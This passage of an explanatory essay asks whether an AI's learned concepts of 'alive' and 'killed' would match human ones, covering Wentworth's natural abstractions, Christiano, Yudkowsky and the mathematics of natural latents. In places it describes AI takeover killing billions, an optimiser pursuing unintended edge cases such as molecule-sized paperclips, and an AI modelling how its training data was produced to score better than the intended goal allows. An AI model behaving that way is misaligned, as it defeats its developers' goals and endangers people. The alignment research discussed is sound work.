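Once a learner has these concepts, the claim that specifying the goal takes little further information looks strong. It would take only a few extra bits to specify whether the goal covers future people, and a few more to specify whether the AI must prevent deaths as well as not cause them. Choosing the right concept may be harder than the bit count suggests, because an AI that has the concept "alive" will also have the concept "looks alive to the people who check", and the two almost always agree in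 ordinary training data. Experiments that tie a model's goals to one of its concepts can show how often training ties them to the wrong one.

### Asking the people concerned

Christiano has a separate argument, which would still matter if natural abstractions turned out to be rarer than Wentworth thinks. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that an AI doesn't need precisely the right form of care to avoid murdering the people it wants to help, because it could consult them.

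Christiano asks readers to imagine humans arriving among a weaker species that can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as our own. The humans gain nothing by killing these creatures and care about them very slightly. If the creatures made it clear that they regarded a plan as no better than murder, most people would drop it and try something else. Christiano allows that some utilitarians might go ahead without much reflection, but thinks this would be unusual. To avoid killing everyone, the humans would only have to avoid outcomes that the creatures considered as bad as death, which doesn't require working out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection.

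He means care for particular individuals. People like the look of cows, he says, and highly optimised cow-shaped objects might satisfy that liking better, but people also care a little about whether the actual cows get what they want. An AI that cared about people in this way would have no reason to replace them with improved copies, because the copies would do nothing for the people they replaced.

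One reader of the exchange pointed out that anyone afraid of harming an alien species by helping it could leave it alone. Another thought that "we don't want to die" was such a simple and deep-rooted wish that almost any way of reading human preferences would pick it up.

Consulting people would deal with many of the cases that make "alive" and "killed" hard to define. An AI wouldn't need a theory of personal identity to decide whether uploading someone amounts to killing them, because it could ask that person and accept a refusal. Asking doesn't work for permanently unconscious patients or people who don't yet exist, and it wouldn't remove Soares's worry about a series of small changes that each seem acceptable. The AI would also need some concept of a person to know whom to ask.

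### Knowing what "alive" means without caring

Wentworth's hypothesis and the four-step argument concern the concepts an AI has and how much information it takes to build a goal from them, so neither implies that an AI will care whether anyone lives.

Even if an AI forms a simple representation of human values, Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives only a 10 to 20% chance that further training will make it pursue them. He puts the chance of both happening at about 10%. Any data on what people want is only a proxy for what they want, and an AI can often score better by modelling how people produced the data. The data would have to be good enough to favour the real goal but too noisy to reveal how people had collected it, and he says there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

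In a reply to Wentworth's 2024 post, Yudkowsky doubted that current methods could reliably aim an AI at anything its builders intended, even if the AI had the right concept. Wentworth said he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One of his hopes is that researchers will learn to find a concept inside a model and make it the target of the model's planning. Another commenter expected AIs to represent human values fairly explicitly, because this helps predict what people will do, but saw no particular reason for the AIs' own values to resemble them.

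Christiano thinks some AIs might care a little about people, for reasons that don't depend on natural abstractions. Besides the human precedent, he points out that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and that developers train AIs to behave kindly towards people. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

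## The case that what people value draws the boundaries

The four-step reply to the critics assumes that a concept formed for prediction depends little on what people value. Yudkowsky disputed this in *Unnatural Categories* (2008), long before Wentworth proposed his hypothesis, and "dead" was one of his main examples. He argued that people draw the line between fatal and merely dangerous harm partly to keep track of what they want to avoid. A learner whose only goal was to predict the world might have no reason to draw it in the same place.

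### Two poisons

The essay begins with the word "poison". Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots, water and oxygen are not, but nobody could sort them by looking. You would have to give each one to a person and see what happened. Even this test needs conditions, since a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal. Roughly, a fatal poison is a substance that in a small dose disrupts the body's chemistry and leaves the person dead, so the definition of "fatal poison" depends on the definition of "dead".

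Yudkowsky has an imagined speaker defend both concepts. The speaker says that living and dead humans form compact clusters, because the members of each group share many properties that occur together. "Poison" is messier, since substances can harm a body in many ways, but an experiment can always settle whether something is poisonous. The speaker adds that a concept is natural if people need it to predict what they will observe. Wentworth would later make a similar argument.

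Yudkowsky then compares two poisons. One makes a kidney wither. The other kills nearly all the neurons in the brain, leaving just enough to keep the body breathing while a hospital provides food. The speaker calls the kidney poison dangerous but not fatal, because a person can live with one kidney, and calls the brain poison fatal. Yudkowsky objects that both poisons destroy organs, and that prediction doesn't require people to put them in different categories. He says people do so because they care much more about the brain.

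The distinction helps people make choices. Someone who has to swallow one of the two will want to know which is fatal and won't care which is red or green, although colour is far easier to check. In Yudkowsky's terms, the boundary comes partly from a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much someone values it. People group together the outcomes they most want to avoid.

Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. For example, if electrodes stimulated the pleasure centre of someone's brain for ever, most people would decide whether this was "true happiness" by asking whether it was good. He thinks "person" and "murder" work the same way. He imagines another poison that turns most of a woman's cerebral cortex to fluid but leaves her breathing. A DNA test can show that she is human, and giving her a maths problem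 can show that she no longer reasons. But no test can show whether the poison killed her until people agree on which facts matter, and he considers which facts matter a moral question.

### Paperclips nobody thought of

Yudkowsky's other example is the paperclip. Most people use paperclips without valuing them for their own sake, so when they find an odd-looking one, they check whether it holds papers together. Suppose someone did value paperclips for their own sake and wanted an AI to make as many as possible. They would show it paperclips and near misses such as staples and glue sticks, test it on new examples, and make the resulting concept its goal once it answered correctly.

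The AI later becomes powerful and considers filling the universe with paperclips the size of molecules. Its trainer never imagined these, but would have decided, after some agonising, that they were not real paperclips. The AI's concept matched the trainer's in every training case and test, but differed on this one. Edge instantiation explains why a strong optimiser would look for such a case, and the paperclip example shows why the training data might not settle it.

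This sort of difference rarely matters for prediction, just as it rarely matters whether the concept "fish" includes whales. If something new turns up, a learner can invent another concept for it. But a goal has to cover the new object already, because the AI must decide whether to make it.

Yudkowsky argues that if an AI were to ask its trainer what counts as a paperclip, "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" would need definitions of their own. Another reader imagined an AI that identifies its owner from a DNA sequence, brain scans and personal records, then meets a rival superintelligence that has simulated vast numbers of beings who fit the description but want something else entirely. That failure is very exotic. Christiano's proposal to consult people requires less, since an AI that wants to avoid murdering its neighbours only has to recognise when they refuse.

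In *Humean degree of freedom* (2016), Yudkowsky names the general problem after David Hume, who argued that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want. A concept has a Humean degree of freedom if it depends on the preferences of whoever uses it. For example, someone might tell an AI to report any important effects of an action. Every action has countless effects, including the movement of air molecules, so the AI can't pick out the important ones without knowing what the person cares about.

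Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* contrasts such concepts with those whose boundaries depend on physics. A sufficiently clever AI will discover general relativity, and any concept that relies on general relativity will then be simple to define. If a concept's boundary depends on value judgements, the AI may not find a short definition however much it learns about its environment, and somebody has to supply the missing part. In the notation used earlier, a better world model W may not reduce that part of K(G | W).

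However, people and their opinions are part of the environment too. An AI trained on human writing can learn how people have judged thousands of deaths, including disputed ones. The environment lacks information only on cases that people haven't judged or still disagree about.

### What prediction can separate

The comparison between the two poisons is less convincing than the paperclip example. If Anna, the resident whose life an AI was trying to predict, takes the kidney poison, almost every prediction about her still holds once she recovers. She goes to work, answers her messages and objects if someone takes her car. If she takes the brain poison, all of this stops at once and never resumes. An AI that didn't care about Anna would still need to distinguish the poisons to predict her emails and her bank account.

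Yudkowsky is therefore wrong if he means that only human concern distinguishes the brain from the kidney. But to predict what happens next, an AI must also distinguish the brain poison from one that stops Anna's heart for good. After the brain poison, her body stays warm, digests food, heals cuts and can catch pneumonia. A good model of the town needs one variable for whether her body is working and another for whether her mind is. The AI can track both without deciding which one "alive" refers to, but defining a survival goal requires that decision.

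So the boundaries do depend partly on values, but that part may be small. Learning to predict the world already produces the candidate boundaries, so values are needed only to choose among them. Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, and choosing among sixteen takes four.

Terry's case needs more, because damage to a cortex comes in degrees. Seven bits are enough to mark a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 100, but somebody first has to decide whether the scale measures awareness, memory, the ability to communicate or the chance of recovery. Two people could agree about everything a brain scan shows and still choose different scales.

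Someone defending Yudkowsky might answer that values also affect what people want to predict. A kidney specialist who was interested only in blood chemistry might find that the kidney poison changed more of the readings. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* distinguishes caring how well a model predicts certain data from caring about features of the model itself, such as which things it puts in the same category. The specialist chooses the data according to their interests, but facts about kidneys then determine which categories predict those data well. A relative has a preference about the category itself if they insist that Anna is alive because calling her "dead" would let the hospital stop feeding her.

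### Learners with other senses and purposes

*Abstractions are not Natural* takes the point about interests much further, arguing that when two learners share a concept, it is almost entirely because the learners themselves are alike. For instance, if one learner has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept "blue".

The essay uses a small game to isolate the effect of goals. A program can move a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each pixel and needs no general concepts, but one that has to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

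Suppose a second short program scores points for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. It will use the concepts "rim" and "centre" but won't need "top half". Both programs have the same board and limits, but they form different concepts because their goals differ. The essay concludes that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With enough such conditions, the hypothesis would mean only that identical systems form identical concepts.

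In the comments, Wentworth accepts that learners need mostly the same environment, but he rejects the other conditions. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they were capable enough. He agrees that the hypothesis would be false if learners with different goals failed to converge, but only if those goals require general-purpose abilities and the learners acquire them. Neither pixel program meets this requirement, since each can do only one simple task.

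Wentworth has elsewhere used a game to illustrate the sort of goal he has in mind. The players find out what counts as winning only late in the game. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information and to build tools that would help with almost any objective. They learn many concepts that they may never need. In a follow-up to his comments on the essay, he argues that any reasoning that takes little computation and is correct has to use natural abstractions.

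Another reader changed the game so that both programs play on the same board. Each then has to predict what the other will do, so the program whose goal involves the rim also has to learn "top half". Similarly, an AI that doesn't value human life would still have to learn what people mean by "alive" to predict what they will do.

This makes it very likely that a capable AI would have the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is free of values. The rim program learns "top half" only because of its rival's goal. An AI could likewise learn "what people count as alive" as a fact about human behaviour, including any value judgements people have built into it. It would then know how people judge familiar cases, but would have to guess how they would judge new ones.

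The essay suggests that small changes to a learner's goals might alter its concepts only slightly, so that only a very strange goal would produce very strange concepts. This could turn the dispute into a matter of degree. Testing it would require measures of how similar two goals are and how similar two sets of concepts are, which the essay doesn't provide.

### Electrons, actions and effort

Yudkowsky had written that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but his 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* was milder. He expected some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what can be done with things, and the least in concepts that depend on the workings of the mind that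 uses them.

Yudkowsky gives "easy to understand" as an example of a concept that depends on the mind using it. How easy something is depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method can solve them. Yudkowsky thinks human values also depend heavily on the human mind. He thinks most people don't notice when a definition depends on the mind in this way, because they assume the boundary is out in the world.

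When someone asked for examples of concepts that don't depend on the thinker, a reply listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Another commenter objected to "marriage". If a couple get a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say they were never married, while the commenter would say they were. Both know what happened, but they give different weight to religion and law. Similarly, people who agree on a patient's condition can disagree over whether the patient is alive because they give weight to different things.

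Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do when they think about their own work. But he thought any mind might need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans, though he wasn't confident of this. If so, developers could use the concept, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it. He also said that the first jobs he would give a powerful AI are in science and engineering, and should need few such concepts. That doesn't help much with a survival goal, which is itself about people.

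In core cases, "alive" is a natural concept, as "electron" is. Any observer can predict Anna's temperature and her habit of answering messages, whatever its own mind is like. "Alive" is less clearly a natural concept in hard cases. People may give so much weight to consciousness because they are conscious themselves, and a mind that worked differently could understand the distinction between conscious and unconscious without finding it important.

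Whether someone is dead can also depend on what an agent is able to do, because most definitions require death to be irreversible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, "cannot be reversed" may mean that reversal is physically impossible, or only that nobody has the equipment or permission to attempt it. An AI that could repair frozen brains might consider some people alive whom every doctor today would pronounce dead, which would be a fairly harmless difference. It would be much more dangerous if the same AI considered nobody dead as long as it had stored a scan of their brain.

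"Killed" is inherently about action, so Yudkowsky's ordering suggests it would transfer less well than "alive". People don't call everything that contributes to a death killing. If a patient starves because a nurse withheld food, most people would say the nurse killed the patient. Most would not say this of a stranger who could have sent food and didn't, even though the patient would have lived if either had acted. Only the nurse had a duty to provide food, and that difference concerns what people owe one another. An AI could learn the pattern from trials and newspapers, but these contain few precedents for the actions open to an AI that controls the planet.

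### A real core without an exact edge

Philosophers have long argued about whether categories such as "tiger" exist in nature, as what they call natural kinds, or only in human practice. One traditional view is that every natural kind has an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else does. The opposite view is that people create the categories by convention. Fuzzy boundaries seem to support this view, and the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that if a category has them, people must be doing the grouping.

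The philosopher Richard Boyd took a position in between. He proposed that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. (Biologists call a process "homeostatic" when it keeps a body's internal state steady.) A member of the kind may lack some of the usual properties, and borderline cases may have only half of them. The kind is still real, because the mechanism is real and explains why someone who observes a few of the properties can usually infer the others.

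*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) argues that a disease's symptoms, biological signs, likely course and response to treatment occur together because a single mechanism in the body produces them. Doctors can disagree about how high blood sugar must be to count as diabetes without doubting that diabetes exists.

"Alive" fits Boyd's account well. The heart pumps blood to the lungs and brain, the lungs supply that blood with oxygen, and the brain drives breathing. If one of them fails completely and nobody intervenes, the others soon fail too. The usual marks of life therefore appear and disappear together, whatever anyone values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Winston Chiong, who holds that death has many typical features, such as unconsciousness, the absence of a heartbeat and physical decay, but no exact definition. According to the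 entry, it is too early to judge whether this approach succeeds.

Boyd's theory also helps to explain hard cases, which appear when something interrupts the mechanism or replaces part of it. A ventilator, for example, replaces the brain's part in breathing, and the modern medical and legal disputes about death began with patients on ventilators. An AI that understood the mechanism could recognize a hard case even if it didn't know how people would want it to decide. *Unnatural Categories* mentions two ways it could then be cautious, by avoiding borderline cases or by treating anyone whose status is uncertain as a person.

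*Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* restates Boyd's theory in terms of information, which brings it closer to Wentworth's. It uses this version to explain how a species can be a single natural kind even when its members take very different forms, as caterpillars and butterflies do. The same approach should work for "human", which has to cover newborn babies as well as adults.

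Values may still influence how mechanisms are identified. In 2009 the philosopher Carl Craver argued that people's interests help determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where each one begins and ends. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2021) examines two attempts to repair the theory, one of which leaves out what causes the properties to cluster, and argues that both have drawbacks.

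A patient who is awake but paralysed may need a ventilator to breathe, and everyone agrees that this patient is alive, so relying on a machine doesn't make someone dead. Many people would still call a brain-dead patient on a ventilator dead, because that patient will never be conscious again. An AI that modelled both patients would register that both hearts are beating and that only one patient is conscious. It would need to know what people care about to decide which of these facts the goal of human survival depends on.

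## What the mathematics guarantees for a concept like "alive"

Good predictions alone don't show that an AI's model contains anything like "alive", because two models can predict equally well and have very different contents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous.

Wentworth and David Lorell have proved that some concepts can't go missing in this way. Their 2025 paper *Natural Latents*, which has the same title as their 2024 work, gives two conditions for such a concept. "Alive" comes close to meeting the condition that matters most in everyday life, but the resulting guarantee allows exceptions, which can include all the hard cases.

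### Two agents who make the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who learn about the same world. Alice might be a doctor and Bob an AI. Both observe two quantities, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings from a patient's heart monitor and brain scan. They agree on the probability of every combination of readings, but they may explain the readings differently.

Each agent's explanation uses a latent variable, a quantity the agent infers but doesn't observe directly. For example, a doctor may infer measles from a fever and a rash, which makes measles a latent variable in the doctor's model. Alice wants to know whether anyone who had Bob's latent variable could work out hers, even though she knows nothing about how Bob thinks.

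Both agents' latents have to satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that they account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Suppose a die may be loaded. The first 500 rolls help to predict the next 500, because they reveal how loaded the die is. Someone who already knew exactly how loaded it was would learn nothing more from them, so the die's bias mediates between the two sets of rolls. If Λ stands for the latent, mediation means that

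P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant if either observation is enough by itself to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame shows the colour.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same value. It also mediates, because someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one chunk by studying the molecules in a distant one.

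Few everyday concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far a concept falls short. They write H(A | B) for the average uncertainty about A that remains once someone knows B. This is one bit if A is a fair coin toss and B gives no information about it, and zero if B determines A. The redundancy error of a latent Λ, ε_red, is an upper limit on both H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). Its mediation error, ε_med, is an upper limit on how many bits of information X₁ adds about X₂ for someone who already knows Λ.

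### How one agent's concept fixes another's

The central theorem links these two conditions. If one variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. When both conditions hold only approximately,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

To see why the bound holds, suppose someone knows Λ but is still unsure about Λ′. Learning X₁ would leave them with at most ε_red of uncertainty, because X₁ almost determines Λ′. The rest of their uncertainty is the information X₁ would give them about Λ′. X₂ also determines Λ′ to within ε_red, so all but at most ε_red of that information is shared with X₂. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med of information. The three amounts add up to the bound, 2ε_red + ε_med.

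Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. They nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in Carol's first batch. A more careful version of the proof halves this figure, so the general bound can be somewhat loose.

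If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and since Bob's latent mediates by assumption, the theorem implies that his latent determines hers. She doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's model.

Conversely, a latent that mediates guarantees a translation only if it is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can't improve their prediction of X₂ by learning X₁ again. He could also use X₂. Alice can't rule out either choice, so to be certain of a translation she needs a latent that she could work out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept under different labels.

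The theorem is useful even if "alive" doesn't mediate, because it only requires Bob's latent to mediate. People who are running have a fast pulse and breathe quickly, so one sign helps to predict the other even for someone who already knows the person is alive. But if "alive" is redundant, any model that fully explains a patient's vital signs contains enough information to work out whether the patient is alive. The model also contains whatever it needs to represent about exertion, age and illness.

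However, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translation is. If Bob's latent is natural and has only two values, one bit is enough to specify which value means "alive". If Bob's latent is X₁ itself, and X₁ records the position of every molecule in the patient's body, the theorem guarantees only that some function turns this record into "alive" or "dead". That function could be as long as a definition of "tree" in terms of particles. So a developer who wants the goal G to have a short description given the AI's world model W, meaning a small K(G | W), needs the AI to use a natural latent or something close to one.

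### A worked example with two signs of life

The theorem's usefulness for "alive" depends on how reliable the signs of life are. As an invented example, not taken from Wentworth and Lorell's paper, suppose a set of records covers equal numbers of living and dead people. For each person, the records show whether a sensor has detected a heartbeat and whether the person has replied to a message this week. Each of these two signs is wrong with probability q, and the errors are independent.

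Let Λ be whether the person is alive, in Alice's sense of the word. Because the errors are independent, someone who knows Λ learns nothing about one sign from the other, so mediation is exact. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains after seeing one sign, which is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The guaranteed bound for Bob's latent, which by assumption also mediates exactly, is twice this number. "Alive or dead?" is a yes-or-no question with even odds, so there is at most one bit of uncertainty to resolve.

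| Chance that a sign is wrong | Redundancy error (bits) | Limit on remaining uncertainty (bits) | Most often that a best guess could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 29% |
| 11% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.44 | 50% |

The last column gives the highest error rate the theorem allows for someone who knows Bob's latent and guesses what Alice would say. For a yes-or-no variable, low remaining uncertainty means that the best guess is right with high probability, because its chance of being wrong is at most half the uncertainty in bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low uncertainty may not guarantee such a reliable guess in general.

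The guarantee is strong when the signs are wrong one time in a thousand. Whatever concepts Bob has, his latent then leaves at most 0.023 bits of uncertainty about who is alive. Once the signs are wrong 11% of the time, the limit reaches one bit, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Even under the strong guarantee, the error rate in this example could be as high as 1.1%, which would mean about 90 million errors among eight billion people. The true number could be far lower or zero. But a survival goal that excluded 90 million people would be a disaster, even though 98.9% accuracy would usually count as a success for a prediction.

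Combining many unreliable signs can help. Suppose there are two bundles of five signs, and each sign is independently wrong 20% of the time. Someone who sees one bundle has about 0.24 bits of uncertainty left about whether the person is alive, so the limit falls from 1.44 bits to 0.47. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping signs this way because their general bound gets worse with more separate observations. They would divide 1,000 rolls of a die into two sets of 500 for the same reason.

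But real signs of life don't fail independently. If Alice considers a brain-dead patient on a ventilator dead, the patient's heartbeat, breathing and warm skin all wrongly indicate life, and adding more signs of the same kind won't correct the error. "Alive" then no longer accounts for the dependence between the signs. As with the two poisons, Bob's model would have to track the body and the mind separately, and that might not settle which of them "alive" refers to.

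### What the average hides

The bound limits average uncertainty across all the cases that Alice and Bob expect to meet. In the example with two signs that are each wrong 0.1% of the time, the signs conflict for about one person in 500. Someone who sees both signs has only about 0.002 bits of uncertainty on average. Nearly all of it comes from the people whose signs conflict, for whom the uncertainty is one full bit because either sign is equally likely to be the wrong one.

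In those cases there is at least a right answer that the signs don't reveal. Hard cases can be worse, because Alice and Bob may know all the facts and still apply different concepts. Suppose Alice counts people as alive if their hearts are beating, Bob counts them as alive if their brains are working, and the two tests give different results for one person in 500. If Alice and Bob each count half of the people as alive, someone who knows Bob's answer has only about 0.021 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

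By the standards of the theorem, this is an excellent translation, yet Alice and Bob disagree about every patient with a beating heart and a dead brain. Across eight billion people, one in 500 would be 16 million. An engineer who tested the translation on a random sample of people would find it 99.8% accurate, and might not notice that the errors were all the same kind.

The figure of 0.021 bits also depends on how common such patients are. If the two tests gave different results for half of all people, Bob's answer would reveal nothing about Alice's. The uncertainty would rise to a full bit, even though neither agent had changed their concept. A guarantee for the present mix of cases can therefore fail if the mix changes, and a powerful AI might change it.

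This makes the disagreement between Wentworth and Yudkowsky more precise. Under the theorem, Wentworth can be right that two very different minds must share nearly all of the information in "alive", while Yudkowsky is also right that those same two minds draw its boundary in different places.

### When the agents' predictions differ

Alice and Bob's agreement about X₁ and X₂ is a strong assumption. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024), Wentworth showed that their natural latents can differ substantially even when their predictions differ only slightly.

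His counterexample uses a cable that carries a message of one million random bits, where X₁ is the message that goes in and X₂ is the message that comes out. If the cable works, the two are identical, and the natural latent is the message itself. If the cable is broken, the output is independent of the input, so there is no dependence to explain and the natural latent is empty.

Alice is almost sure that the cable works, and gives a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ that it is broken. Bob gives the same probability that it works. The distance between their predictions, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is only about 50 bits, which is roughly how much evidence either would need to adopt the other's view. But Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the message, while Bob's contains none. Each latent is almost perfectly natural for the agent who uses it,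 with an error of about one billionth of a bit.

The same thing could happen to "alive". Let X₁ be whether a person's body is working, and X₂ whether their mind is. In a world without ventilators or brain uploads, these nearly always go together, so one variable can represent both. If minds often ran on computers and machines often maintained unconscious bodies, the two could vary independently. There would then be no natural latent linking them, and "alive" would no longer be a useful summary of both. If Alice expected the first world and Bob the second, they could have different concepts without either reasoning badly.

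But calling Alice and Bob's views of the cable close is misleading, because each thinks the other is almost certainly wrong about whether it works. The post concedes that their predictions are intuitively very different, and suggests that its measure of closeness may be at fault. One commenter argued that two learners with slightly different training data wouldn't disagree in this way. Another thought a sensible agent would keep both theories of the cable, with a separate latent for each, instead of summarising them with one. People who follow the news about brain uploading already do something like this with "alive".

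The post partially fixes this by replacing each agent's latent with one that includes some random noise. Alice's new latent is usually the message but occasionally noise, while Bob's is usually noise but occasionally the message. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each possible value of the latent would imply about the message. A proof added to the post a month later shows that this construction always works to some extent, although the bound gets worse as the number of variables rises.

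Another approach is to look for concepts that work under several theories at once. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers a learner who mixes several theories of the world in some proportion. If a latent stays natural when the proportions change, it is natural under each theory separately. A concept of "alive" that passed this test would be useful both in today's hospitals and in a world full of uploaded minds, but nobody has shown that one exists.

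### The withdrawn proof and its replacement

Many useful variables don't meet the redundancy condition, because no single observation reveals their exact value. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work gave the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone in the room has goose pimples. Once you've seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples, but you still don't know it exactly.

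Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like this a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent is one that either observation alone almost completely determines, and the translation theorem in their 2025 paper applies only to this kind. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors exists too. In the room, the deterministic latent would be something like "cold or warm", if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature. Similarly, "alive" might be the yes-or-no version of a finer variable that no single sign reveals precisely, such as how well a person's organs are working.

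The conjecture is useful in practice because researchers can test data for stochastic latents fairly easily, but deterministic ones give much cleaner guarantees. The pair offered a reward for a proof in April 2025. That August they published their own, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but later withdrew it because they couldn't repair one of its steps.

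Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe how they found the mistake. They had spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve its bound. One step was supposed to increase the error by only a small multiple, but with Lorell's help they found cases in which the increase had no limit.

The two still believed the conjecture. For pairs of yes-or-no variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic latent they could find. For variables with three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

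Finding a proof took seven months. Lorell produced one in August 2026, after about a month of work with AI language models, and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that there is always a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Other researchers, also working with AI models, have since reduced the factor to 96, though it can't be lower than about 1.95. They have also proved a version for more than two observations.

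The size of this factor matters for a concept that carries only one bit. In the example with two signs of life, a variable that never changes would have a total error of at most one bit, so a guarantee of one bit is useless. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent needs a total error below about 0.01 bits for the theorem to guarantee anything better. If the true factor is close to 2, an error of just under half a bit would be small enough.

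The translation theorem didn't depend on the withdrawn step, so it was valid even before the new proof. The new proof extends it to concepts that people first identify through a stochastic latent, provided the errors are small enough.

### What the theorems leave open

Critics of Wentworth's programme raised several objections in 2023, before he and Lorell had developed natural latents. He accepted many of them, and the later mathematics answers some.

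One objection was that Wentworth's early theorems held only for infinitely many variables or infinite distances, whereas most concepts are useful at a limited range. For example, the speed of a spinning gear matters to someone nearby, but noise wipes out all trace of it long before it could reach another galaxy. One critic asked how such a theorem could explain the concept of a window, given that there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the finite case was the right one to study and admitted that it was harder than he had expected. An early post on *Natural Latents* describes the ability to handle approximation as "a major piece missing previously". The bound of ε_med + 2ε_red applies to just two observations, so this objection is now weak.

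The choice of observations is a more persistent problem. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and which facts are redundant can depend on the division. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, so this fact is redundant. But a physicist might describe the same pair by their midpoint and the distance between them. The distance may reveal nothing about which side they are on, in which case that fact is no longer redundant.

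Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them in space and time. His critics weren't convinced because physicists use both descriptions of the particles. For "alive", an obvious choice is to divide the evidence by organ or by moment, and either would make the concept fairly redundant in ordinary cases. Dividing it into facts about bodies and facts about minds would show more clearly where the concept fails.

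The theorems also concern how much information a latent contains, but not how hard that information is to extract. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, yet reading it without the key may take longer than the age of the universe. In principle, an AI's latent could likewise determine who is alive in a form that is impractical to read. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism in 2023 and said he was already working on how minds represent their abstractions. The 2025 theorem still uses entropy, which does not measure how long a computation takes. Researchers who want to find "alive" inside an AI and use it in a goal therefore need the concept to be in a form they can read.

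Wentworth and Lorell prove what follows if one agent has a natural latent and the other's latent mediates. The largest gap is that they don't prove that training produces either. Their informal reason to expect it builds on Wentworth's point that limited learners have to summarise, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two observations are connected. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from either observation alone, so a system that has to work when an input is missing should tend to track it.

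In 2023 critics worried that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis, although Wentworth regarded it as mostly an empirical claim. He replied that he had tried some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and had plenty of less formal evidence for a rough version of the idea.

One critic, who had once hoped to build a similar theory, suspected that natural abstractions would be too common. A definition loose enough to include windows would also include many other things, and a mind's design, training and goals would heavily influence which of them it used. If "has a beating heart" and "has a working brain" are both natural, the theorem provides no way to choose between them.

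## How people and animals form concepts of life and death

Researchers can observe whether children and animals actually acquire concepts such as "alive", a question that Wentworth and Lorell's theorems leave open. If "alive" and "dead" are natural concepts, a child in Berlin and a child in the Amazon rainforest should acquire them at about the same age, even if one has seen far more death. Some other species might acquire simpler versions.

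### What children know about death, and when

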